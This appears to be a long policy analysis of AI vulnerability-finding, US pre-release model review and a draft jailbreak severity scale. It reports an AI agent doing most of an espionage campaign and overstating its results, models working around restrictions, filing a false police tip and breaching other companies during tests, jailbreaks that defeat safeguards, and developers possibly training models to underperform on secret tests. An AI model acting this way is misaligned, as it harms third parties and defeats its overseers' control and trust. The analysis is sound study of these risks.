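Checking AI findings before reporting them helps a great deal. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects. Athena, a coalition of about two dozen companies, also removes duplicates and writes patches. By late June it had developed more than 2,000 patches for 500 projects, according to SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open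 source bug fixes* (2026). A maintainer still has to accept a patch before most users benefit from it.

### What governments and Anthropic offered

The US government mainly offered coordination. In July it launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse called for by Executive Order 14409, which set aside no money for repairs (Hale, 2026, *White House launches 'Gold Eagle' cybersecurity clearinghouse*). Experts told Geller (2026, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*) that the government's promises were overblown but that the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. Such guidance is useful to a hospital with 200 updates to install, but it does not help the volunteers who have to write those updates.

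Governments moved much faster when specific flaws became an emergency. On the evening of 20 October, the maintainers of PHP, the programming language behind nearly 70% of websites, warned of two critical vulnerabilities. Dozens of government agencies issued urgent warnings overnight (Greig, 2026, *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities*). By the time PHP released a fix the next day, attacks had begun and government websites in Europe and elsewhere had gone offline (Krebs, 2026, *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today*).

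The PHP emergency was sudden and public, and every agency knew what to tell people. A backlog that grows by 18 reports a day gives agencies no such moment to respond to. Yet the emergency showed what a single report in a backlog can lead to, and PHP depends on a small number of volunteers. Quintin (2026), in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source*, argues that companies should give such projects both money and people. A month later, in an interview quoted in Slashdot's *Will AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Lead to Better Funding for Critical Open Source Projects?* (2026), PHP Foundation board member Nils Adermann was pessimistic about whether anyone would care enough to act.

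In October, Anthropic responded to its own bottleneck by launching OSS Scanner, which scans open-source projects for free and sends the results straight to their maintainers without human review. Penetration testers examined 97 serious findings from an early version and judged that 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure. Eleven were genuine but duplicated other findings, and one was wrong. Those results are much better than curl's, perhaps partly because the testers looked only at findings rated high or critical.

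Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page says the service is for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Overwhelmed projects need help with repairs more than they need another source of reports. Anthropic says it includes a patch with its reviewed reports where possible and agrees on a pace before sending many to one project. It also offers eligible maintainers six months of its Claude Ultra subscription.

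In November Anthropic also shortened its disclosure deadlines. From January 2027 it will normally give maintainers 30 days to fix a high or critical flaw before publishing it, and 45 days for other flaws, down from 90 days. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) justifies this by saying that when one model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too, so bugs no longer stay secret for three months. The company will negotiate longer periods for flaws that nobody can fix quickly, such as those in critical infrastructure.

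A shorter deadline gives users an earlier chance to protect themselves if attackers are finding the same flaws. Otherwise, publication tells attackers about flaws that maintainers have had less time to repair. Anthropic reports that rediscovery is becoming more common but gives no rate, so it is hard to tell which effect is larger. The deadline also does nothing about the thousands of confirmed flaws that Anthropic has not yet reported, because it starts only when a flaw is reported.

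Governments probably did too little about the backlog. Officials could see in May that maintainers had patched 6% of the reported flaws, and paying people to check reports and write patches would have cost little compared with a night like that of 20 October. Companies did some of this work, but far too little to stop the backlog from growing.

The size of the harm is less certain. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 published vulnerabilities it credits to Anthropic. This is reassuring about publicly recorded flaws, many of which already have a fix, but it is weak evidence about unpatched ones, because an attacker who finds one has good reason to keep it secret.

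### An espionage campaign run largely by an AI agent

Five months before the US government warned banks about Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that hackers were already using an older product to break into organisations. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published on 13 November 2025, describes attacks on about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A small number of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the attackers.

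The hackers used Claude Code, an AI agent for programming. They told it that it was working on defensive tests for a security company, and they divided the attack into tasks that each looked innocent. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80 to 90% of the work, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. The agent sometimes claimed to have passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the hackers had to check its results.

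Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September. Over the next ten days it banned accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It told the public two months later.

Security researchers doubted the claim about autonomy more than the claim that attacks had taken place. Anthropic did not publish indicators of compromise, such as internet addresses and file fingerprints, that other organisations could have looked for in their own records. Nobody outside the company could check the figure of 80 to 90% autonomy. In *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Ars Technica's Dan Goodin quoted experts who found it odd that attackers should get so much more out of these models than everyone else does. The hackers mostly used ordinary open-source tools, so the AI gave them speed and saved labour rather than new techniques,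 which let a few people attack many targets at once.

In the United States, much of the public response was to ask questions. Two House subcommittees heard from Anthropic's Logan Graham on 17 December. In January 2026 CAISI asked for comments on the security of AI agents, but it focused mostly on how to stop outsiders from hijacking an agent, which is a different problem from a spy using one as intended.

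This may or may not have been an under-response. Anthropic had already stopped the campaign and told the victims, and companies that followed existing advice on passwords and updates would have been safer against these attacks too. Agencies may also have warned likely targets privately. But officials could, with little effort, have asked for Anthropic's logs and published their own assessment of how much the agent had done. Banks and regulators would then have had better evidence than Anthropic's own account when Mythos Preview arrived in April.

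### AI-designed proteins and orders for DNA

Biologists routinely order DNA from companies that make it to specification. Many of these companies use software to compare each order with sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins, and a person reviews the matches. AI tools can now design a protein that might work the same way as a natural one despite having a very different sequence. Software that looks for similar sequences could miss an order for that protein's DNA.

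Bruce Wittmann, of Microsoft, and colleagues used open-source AI tools to generate more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern, then ran the sequences through four biosecurity screening programs. The programs recognised the natural proteins well but missed many of the variants, and some did much worse than others. *Science* published the results in October 2025 as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*.

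The team made none of the proteins. They compared structures on computers to predict which variants were most likely to keep their function, so nobody knows how many would be harmful. The result shows a gap in the software, but it is weaker evidence about what an attacker could do. An attacker would also have to produce the protein and use it.

Wittmann and colleagues began the work in 2023. They treated the gap as security researchers treat a serious software flaw, telling government bodies and the makers of screening software well before they published. Developers updated their programs, which then caught on average about 97% of the variants most likely to work.

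The paper left out the details that would be most useful for evading screening. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit, holds the data and sorts it into tiers by sensitivity. Researchers who want access have to explain who they are and why they need it. In 2012 US officials looked for a way to do the same with the two bird flu papers but failed to find one.

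The repair was prompt, but it protects people only if DNA companies use the software. Under a 2024 US framework, scientists with federal funding were to buy from companies that screen. President Trump's May 2025 order on biological research gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework, and they missed that deadline. By late November 2026, NIH had published its screening guidance, which does not bind buyers without federal funding.

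The UK government issued voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory, but the proposal has no legal force until the European Parliament and member governments approve it.

The scientists and software developers clearly responded well, because they closed most of the gap before disclosing it publicly. Governments did less well. Screening costs little compared with the harm a pathogen could do, and officials had known for years that voluntary rules let careless companies undercut careful ones. Still, this was not a clear under-response, because most large suppliers already screen and no known attack has come through the gap. The missed US deadline is harder to excuse, since the government set it itself.

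### Agents that acted on real systems during tests

In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during tests and work inside the company. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

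In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, and Anthropic called the overall impact minimal. But the company took two months to detect and report the incident, which the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

Anthropic then suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It could do this at once, which suggests that it could have limited access earlier, or at least checked more quickly what its agents were doing. A false murder tip could waste detectives' time or put an innocent person under suspicion. A developer that tests agents on the open internet should expect some of them to behave unexpectedly.

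Anthropic was mainly responsible for the inadequate response. The police could not respond to an AI system's false tip while it looked like ordinary spam. It is harder to say whether federal officials should have required developers to isolate such tests beforehand, because the known damage was so small. A legal deadline for reporting incidents would have shortened only the part of the delay after Anthropic noticed the incident.

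## Government review before a model is released

With Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, the US government tried to examine dangerous AI models before any customer has them. The order states that developers do not need permission to release a model. Ten days later, the Commerce Department issued its export order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and developers have since had reason to doubt that they can safely refuse a government request.

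### What the order provides

Section 3 of the order, in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to set up two things. One is a classified set of tests of how well AI models can find and exploit software flaws, with a threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The NSA's director decides which models cross it, after consulting the national cyber director and other officials. The other is a voluntary framework through which a developer can:

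- ask the government whether a model it is still building is a covered one
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners"
- help choose those partners, which get the model early so that they can protect critical infrastructure

Under the order, the 30-day government review comes before a model's release to its first outside partners, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes it the same way. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, instead places the 30 days before the model's public release. The difference matters when a developer releases a model in stages. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its Glasswing partners on 7 April, so under the order the review would have come in March.

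"Up to 30 days" sets a maximum but no minimum, so a developer could comply by offering two days. An earlier draft, which Trump declined to sign in May, had 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. That would have been hard to reconcile with the pace of releases, since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra by 4 September and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, about 75 days later, on 17 November.

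The tests cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that was very good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would not qualify for review. The threshold determines only which models the government examines. Section 3 contains no standard for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release and does not mention testing safeguards, although the dispute over Fable 5 was entirely about them.

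Two provisions in section 2 deal with how defenders benefit from early access. One requires the cybersecurity agency to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools, including covered models "where appropriate". If the agency does this well, small banks will depend less on a developer's choice of partners than they did with Mythos Preview. Under the other, the clearinghouse that became Gold Eagle is supposed to stop companies from scanning the same programs twice.

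Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* objects to combining secret tests with a final decision by the NSA's director. The NSA knows more about real attacks than a civilian laboratory does, but it also breaks into foreign computers, so it has its own reasons to want early access to a model that finds flaws. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, published the week Anthropic released Fable 5, described a directive curbing CAISI, which had shared information about models' capabilities with the public. CAISI still tested Fable 5's repaired safeguards later that month, but the executive order moved the most important judgement from CAISI, which publishes some of its work, to the NSA, which publishes little.

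### How GPT-5.6 reached the public

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. After it showed officials its plans and the model's capabilities, they asked it to start with a smaller release. That day, it released the model only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, quotes the company's announcement and a post in which Sam Altman called the change "bad news". Altman added that OpenAI was working with the government to make the model generally available as fast as it could.

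On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved OpenAI's broad launch, which took place on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch.

Officials did not yet have a framework, since the order gave them until 1 August to write it. They and OpenAI improvised a process close to the one the order describes, with early government access, a list of trusted partners and a wait of less than 30 days. In the passage Conner quotes, OpenAI mentions the government's request but no test that GPT-5.6 had to pass. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the 13 days went into testing the model, fixing something or waiting for an official to decide.

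### Releases since July

Google said on 21 July that it had given the government access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before releasing it, according to Forlini. The government's role in OpenAI's later releases is much less clear. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* that GPT-6 Astra came out in early September, about a month after OpenAI paused it for triggering safety protocols. At the end of September, the company pulled another release after widespread security worries, and Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, expected this to delay GPT-6.1.

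Either delay could have been OpenAI's own decision or could have followed a call from the US government. Because the system is voluntary, outsiders can't tell which.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra without a staged preview. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company made it available on 17 November to paying subscribers and to programmers who build products on its models. Two weeks later, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported on a trial by Britain's AISI, which used its hardest cyber range to see whether models could mount new kinds of attack on a well-defended company network. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 tests. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated technical fault stopped the last one. GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of the model that officials had held back in June, failed every test.

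The government delayed a weaker model for 13 days, but five months later a far stronger one went straight to paying customers. This may be reasonable, since OpenAI may have had better safeguards by November, or officials may have examined Astra privately before the launch. Officials may also have become less cautious. We can't tell which explanation is right without knowing what standard officials applied to each model, and they have not published one.

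### A framework that few people have read

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework by the deadline. It would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went over the framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Forlini describes the document at that meeting as a draft, so it may not have been quite finished.

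Three sources told Axios that the White House did not plan to publish its AI framework and would give details only to participating companies. In *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), Axios expected the framework to set the terms of the government's early access, such as who may handle a model, how officials must protect it from theft and what they may not disclose. These terms matter to developers because a stolen model could be worth billions of dollars to a competitor.

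Companies that officials did not invite to the preview had to guess at the rules. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports the complaint that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. A large developer that has read the rules can plan a launch around a 30-day review, while a small one may first hear of a requirement a week before its launch. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview, although Axios' sources said open-source models were discussed at the August meetings.

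Congress had little more information. Several senators wrote to the administration to ask for details, and by September a coalition from the left and right was calling on it to publish the framework. CBS News confirmed on 10 September, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, that the document was still secret.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested records on the secret US framework for evaluating AI under freedom of information law and sued to get them. The government handed over 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*.

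Allied governments cannot tell whether they count as trusted partners. The European Union declined to comment when Axios asked, and Britain did not reply. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unresolved which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A ban on sharing would be a loss because Britain's AISI publishes much of the best independent evidence about American models. AISI's work on GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that the framework does not prevent foreign testing altogether, though it may restrict what AISI can do before a release.

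### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Scott Bessent as members. The group reports to Trump and Susie Wiles, and Trump said it would consult consumers, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, among others.

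In the week before, Trump had hosted the heads of AI companies at the White House and said they had signed a voluntary accord. The Associated Press describes the accord as a way for the companies to police themselves.

Two months after the announcement, the public knew little about what the task force had done. It could be useful if it settled who decides what to do about a dangerous model. In June the Treasury, the White House, the NSA and Commerce all had a part in the decision. The NSA's director can now classify a model as covered, but that classification does not settle what to do about the model. Trump's announcement gave the task force the job of coordinating and did not mention a power to approve or restrict models.

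### Reviewing early or recalling late

The best argument for review before release is that if officials are going to have doubts about a model, everyone is better off when they have them early. OpenAI lost 13 days of wider sales of GPT-5.6, but its customers had not yet built anything on the model that they had to replace. In contrast, Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 for about 18 days with a few hours' notice.

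That comparison leaves out how often each burden arises. A review burdens developers and customers with every covered model, while a recall does so only when something goes wrong. Suppose, as an invented example, that a recall is ten times as burdensome as a review. If avoiding recalls were the only benefit, reviewing every release would be worthwhile only if it prevented more than one recall for every ten releases. The case for review is stronger when it includes the harm that a dangerous model could do before anyone recalls it. It is strongest for models with downloadable weights, but officials mostly left the developers of those models out of the preview.

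However, a review might not have prevented the June order. AISI had helped probe Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and Amazon's researchers still found their bypass within two days. The classified tests would have confirmed that the underlying model was very good at hacking, which officials had known since April.

If the NSA had already held results for Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and other models on the same tasks, officials could also have checked within hours whether the bypass gave attackers anything new, without relying on Amazon or Anthropic. Routine testing may be more useful for building a record to consult in an emergency than for deciding whether each model can be released.

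Review just before release also comes too late to stop a model from breaking out of its developer's own tests. In July OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic then confirmed three similar incidents, according to Forlini. In August Meta became the third large developer to disclose that one of its models had breached another company's systems during safety testing.

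There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them and stay below the threshold, and attackers could learn which weaknesses worry the government most. But the order classifies only the tests. Axios notes that it neither requires nor forbids publishing the framework. Officials could publish how a developer applies, how long the review may take, who qualifies as a partner and how to contest a decision, while keeping the tests and sensitive security arrangements secret.

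Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to withhold the framework "baffling" and argued that technology this important should not have secret, voluntary rules.

### Licensing without a law

The Center for American Progress argues that the administration has created a licensing system in stages, without asking Congress. In its account, the order stated that it did not create a licence, but the export controls on Anthropic's models then showed developers what could happen if they refused, and two weeks later OpenAI agreed to a request it plainly disliked. The Next Web, a technology news site, describes the secret tests, undisclosed threshold and 30-day window as "a de facto gating mechanism".

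This fairly describes what happened to GPT-5.6. OpenAI told officials about the model, delayed its broad launch at their request and went ahead once they agreed. A driver's licence works similarly, except that the law states what a driver must do to get one. It is less clear whether the description fits GPT-6.2 Astra, because the government's role in that release is unknown.

The critics' second complaint is favouritism. Conner points out that without public rules an administration could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and exclude its Democratic counterpart. It could also delay one company's model and approve one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested, or require a company to change a model's political answers before release. Conner presents these examples as hypothetical. The known cases are more ambiguous. OpenAI,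 which received only a request, had signed a Pentagon contract, while Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court. But officials restricted both companies' models, and Fable 5, unlike GPT-5.6, was already public.

Conner also accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. He writes that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. He objects to a president holding this power alone and using it in secret.

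The lack of an appeal is probably the most serious flaw. A company that agrees to a request has no order to challenge in court, and under section 5(c), the executive order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. A developer that disputed the NSA's classification of its model might also have to do so without having seen the tests, since the order has officials share assessments only "as appropriate". It could refuse the request, wait for an export order and sue over that, but it would risk losing its product in the meantime. A 13-day delay would end before a judge ruled on it.

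A short delay does limited damage even when it is unjustified. The danger is that asking for delays is so convenient that officials will ask more often, for longer delays and for weaker reasons, and that no court or legislature will learn enough to object.

### Other ways to hold a model back

Conner wants Congress to consider giving the president a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the decision. He describes two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at some of this.

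Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the Frontier Act in July. According to Hashim's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*, the bill divides developers into three tiers by size, gives each tier different duties, and requires all of them to publish transparency reports. An earlier draft relied on outside verifiers to examine developers' safety work. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* found that this draft could not force a company to follow a verifier's recommendations, although an aide to Trahan promised that the introduced bill would. The draft's most controversial feature was a three-year block on state laws on AI development. The introduced version blocks fewer of these laws, which matters to states that already require developers to report incidents.

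The outside assessor in Dario Amodei's June proposal would make it harder for officials to block a model out of a grudge and for a developer to dismiss the finding as political. Someone would still have to choose the assessor and define an unacceptable risk. For the definition, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal agencies publish hazard levels for AI within six months, each with required safeguards, much like the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle germs. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, as bank examiners do in banks.

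The UK relies on testing and persuasion. AISI tests models with their developers' cooperation and publishes many of its results, but it cannot stop a release. A developer that ignored a bad result would face little more than embarrassment.

The European Union has the most complete legal rules of the four. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, which a developer can estimate before training starts. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents, but does not need approval before release. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge these decisions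 in court.

The threshold is public but crude, because the amount of computing used to train a model is a poor measure of its danger. A small model trained specifically for hacking could fall below the threshold, although the Commission can also designate such models individually.

| | Who assesses the model | Can the government stop a release? | Can the developer appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US framework | NSA, with secret tests | Not under the order, but export controls are a separate threat | The order creates no right to |
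| Conner's proposal | Left to Congress | Yes, temporarily | Yes |
| Amodei's proposal | Third parties | Yes | He asked for protection against arbitrary decisions |
| UK testing | AISI | No | There is no decision to appeal |
| EU AI Act | The developer, then the Commission | Not by withholding approval, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Yes |

The US government has more technical knowledge of cyber attacks than the European Commission and better access to the developers, and it would not have to give up either advantage under a law like the one Conner wants. Under such a law, Commerce could still have taken Fable 5 offline on 12 June, but it would have had to disclose its reasons and defend them before a judge. The restriction would have lapsed unless officials could justify renewing it.

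## Scoring how serious a finding is

A judge reviewing an order like the one of 12 June would need to know how dangerous the reported jailbreak was, but could learn almost nothing about that from the word "jailbreak". People use it both for Amazon's way of getting Fable 5 to identify a few software flaws and for a prompt that Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training programme MATS, reported to the developer SpaceXAI in October 2025. That prompt worked on a wide variety of harmful requests and produced step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026).

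Officials also can't treat the existence of a jailbreak as an emergency, because every model has them. In June 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt, according to *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* in the newsletter Resilient Cyber. Software engineers have long faced the same problem, because every large program has flaws and nobody can fix them all at once.

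### How software security rates flaws

Most security teams use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a software flaw from 0.0 to 10.0. FIRST, an international forum of incident response teams, maintains it. To score a flaw, an analyst answers a fixed set of questions, such as whether the attacker needs an account on the system, whether success depends on conditions the attacker can't control, and how much the attacker could then read, change or shut down.

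Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021, received the maximum CVSS score, according to CloudSEK's *What is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS)?* (2026). The flaw was in Log4j, free software that many programs use to record events. An attacker could type a specially written line into a login form, and when Log4j recorded the line, the server would fetch and run the attacker's code.

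The current version of CVSS allows about 15 million combinations of answers. According to the *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), the system's designers sorted these into 270 groups, asked experts to compare the groups, and used the comparisons to rank them from least to most severe. They then decided where to divide the ranking into bands. A score from 7.0 to 8.9 is high, and a score of 9.0 or above is critical.

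A high score means that an attack would do a lot of damage, not that one is likely. Research cited by Resilient Cyber found that choosing what to fix by CVSS severity alone works no better than choosing at random. CVSS has optional questions about current attacks and the organisation's own systems, but most organisations don't answer them. The US government nevertheless based its repair deadlines on the score for years. A 2019 directive gave civilian federal agencies 15 days to fix a critical flaw on an internet-facing system and 30 days to fix a high-severity one.

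Security teams have since added other measures, such as the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the probability that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days. Resilient Cyber reports that the system's third version can help an organisation cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work of a CVSS-based strategy.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also publishes a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. When the list began in 2021, federal agencies normally had two weeks to fix a newly discovered flaw on it. CISA added Log4Shell on 10 December 2021 and set a deadline of 24 December. The list is hard to dispute because it relies on confirmed attacks, but this also means a flaw is added only after somebody has been attacked.

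Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a decision tree that ends in an action and not a number. In the version CISA published in 2022, an analyst asks whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, how much control it gives them, and how much the organisation and the public depend on the affected system. The answers lead to one of four decisions:

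- **Act:** fix the flaw as soon as possible.
- **Attend:** fix it sooner than the normal schedule.
- **Track\*:** keep to the normal schedule but watch closely for changes.
- **Track:** keep to the normal schedule.

Log4Shell on a hospital's patient records server would clearly call for "Act". A flaw with the same CVSS score could wait for the next regular update if nobody has exploited it and few people depend on the machine. Resilient Cyber reports that a newer CISA directive, BOD 26-04, has replaced CVSS with SSVC as the basis for federal repair requirements.

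### The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

At the start of July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of the jailbreak severity scale that it had begun writing with other companies in June. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A reviewer scores the jailbreak on four axes:

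| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond available tools? | Public tools or other models can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack does it work on? | A single vulnerability | Many different ones |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort does it take to turn the known technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
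| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill at prompting AI models. A jailbreak that only an expert prompter can perform might still produce an attack that no human hacker could write. Anthropic lowers the score for capability gain if many of the model's answers are wrong. An attacker who receives 100 supposed flaws and has to work out which three are real still supplies much of the expertise.

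The reviewer adds the four scores and converts the total into a level. But if the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Reviewers can use their judgement to raise the calculated level, but they can never lower it. They might raise it when nobody can fix the problem soon, when the jailbreak becomes more dangerous in combination with others, or when it has already revealed a serious unknown flaw in widely used software.

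Anthropic illustrated the scale with hypothetical and historical examples. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports a rating of CJS-4 for a publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safeguards for many kinds of attack, and CJS-0 for a prompt that produces a harmless database attack like those in common tutorials.

Anthropic also uses Log4Shell to show how a rating depends on the date. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell in early December 2021, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have received a high rating because the capability gain would have been large. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 because every scanner already detects Log4Shell.

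Log4Shell still has a CVSS score of 10.0 because an unpatched server is as easy to break into as it was in 2021. Jailbreak ratings, however, can go out of date, so they are useful only when dated, and an official who reads an old one should ask for it to be redone.

### The Fable 5 report on the four axes

The two sides' public accounts of Amazon's report lead to very different ratings. The scores here are rough because neither side described the bypass in these terms in June.

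| Axis | Anthropic's account | The government's account |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | None, since eight other models produced the same exploit demonstration | Very large, since the bypass led to the cyber abilities of Mythos 5 |
| Breadth | Low, since the technique was narrow | High, since it opened those abilities generally |
| Ease of weaponization | High, since ordinary questions were enough | High, for the same reason |
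| Discoverability | Low, since Amazon reported it privately | Low or moderate, since Amazon needed only two days to find it |
| Result | CJS-0 | One of the upper levels |

On Anthropic's account, the reviewer would stop after the capability gain row. The two sides therefore mainly needed to settle what Fable 5 could do through the bypass that other models could not. On 12 June they argued instead about how specific the bypass was, which matters much less if the capability gain is zero.

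A CJS-0 rating would not have meant that the safeguards worked. In June, Anthropic described what the bypass allowed, including one demonstration exploit, as routine defensive work, but in July it listed exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5 should block. A bypass that does no harm on an easy target may still be worth fixing before someone tries it on a difficult one.

### Who does the scoring

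A developer has an interest in giving jailbreaks of its own model a low severity rating. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers like to advertise that their models withstand outside testing, so admitting a serious jailbreak damages their reputation. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers before release. He finds that these developers listen to reports of problems but dispute their severity and decide for themselves when to fix them.

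Reviewers cannot lower the calculated level, so a developer can't get a rating reduced after scoring. But it can still give low scores at the start, and the zero rule makes a zero for capability gain especially tempting, because a developer that persuades itself the gain is zero doesn't have to consider anything else.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent expert to hear appeals. A developer could overrule the expert only if its leaders approved, and would have to include the decision in published statistics. This would be cheap, and it would expose a company that routinely scored too low. The newsletter Resilient Cyber would prefer to hand the whole scale to an independent body such as OWASP, a software security non-profit. Its writer is a founding member of OWASP's AI scoring project, but the concern is reasonable, since software buyers would also distrust a flaw rating that only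 the seller had checked.

### When other models catch up

A jailbreak's rating falls when a competitor releases an equally capable model. Scoring this way helps an official decide whether to restrict a model, but it is a poor way to judge a developer's work, because a careless competitor makes everyone else's jailbreaks look less serious.

Protection varies widely between developers. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI tested and ranked four leading models by how much it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak them into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Research by Barton-Cooper or Gleave found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public.

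Developers can underrate a jailbreak that works on several companies' models. Suppose one prompt gets models from four developers to write exploits. If each developer treats the abilities of the other three jailbroken models as already available to attackers, all four can report a capability gain of zero. Reviewers should compare what the jailbroken model can do with what attackers could do before anyone found the jailbreak.

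The scale could also miss small gains that add up across jailbreaks, as they can across model releases. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, from 0DIN, a programme that pays researchers for finding flaws in AI systems, shows how many jailbreaks can accumulate. Officials can't tell from that count how serious any of the 11 was, and rating each one separately wouldn't tell them how much an attacker could do with all of them.

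### Whether the scores can be added

Capability gain and discoverability seem too different to add together. Their sum can give the same total to two findings that few security teams would consider equally urgent. Suppose that each of the four axes runs from 0 to 4. A jailbreak that gives expert-level help against a single target, takes great skill to use, and is known only to the finder and the developer scores 4 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 4. Another that is slightly useful, slightly broad, fairly hard to use and fairly hard to find scores 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4.

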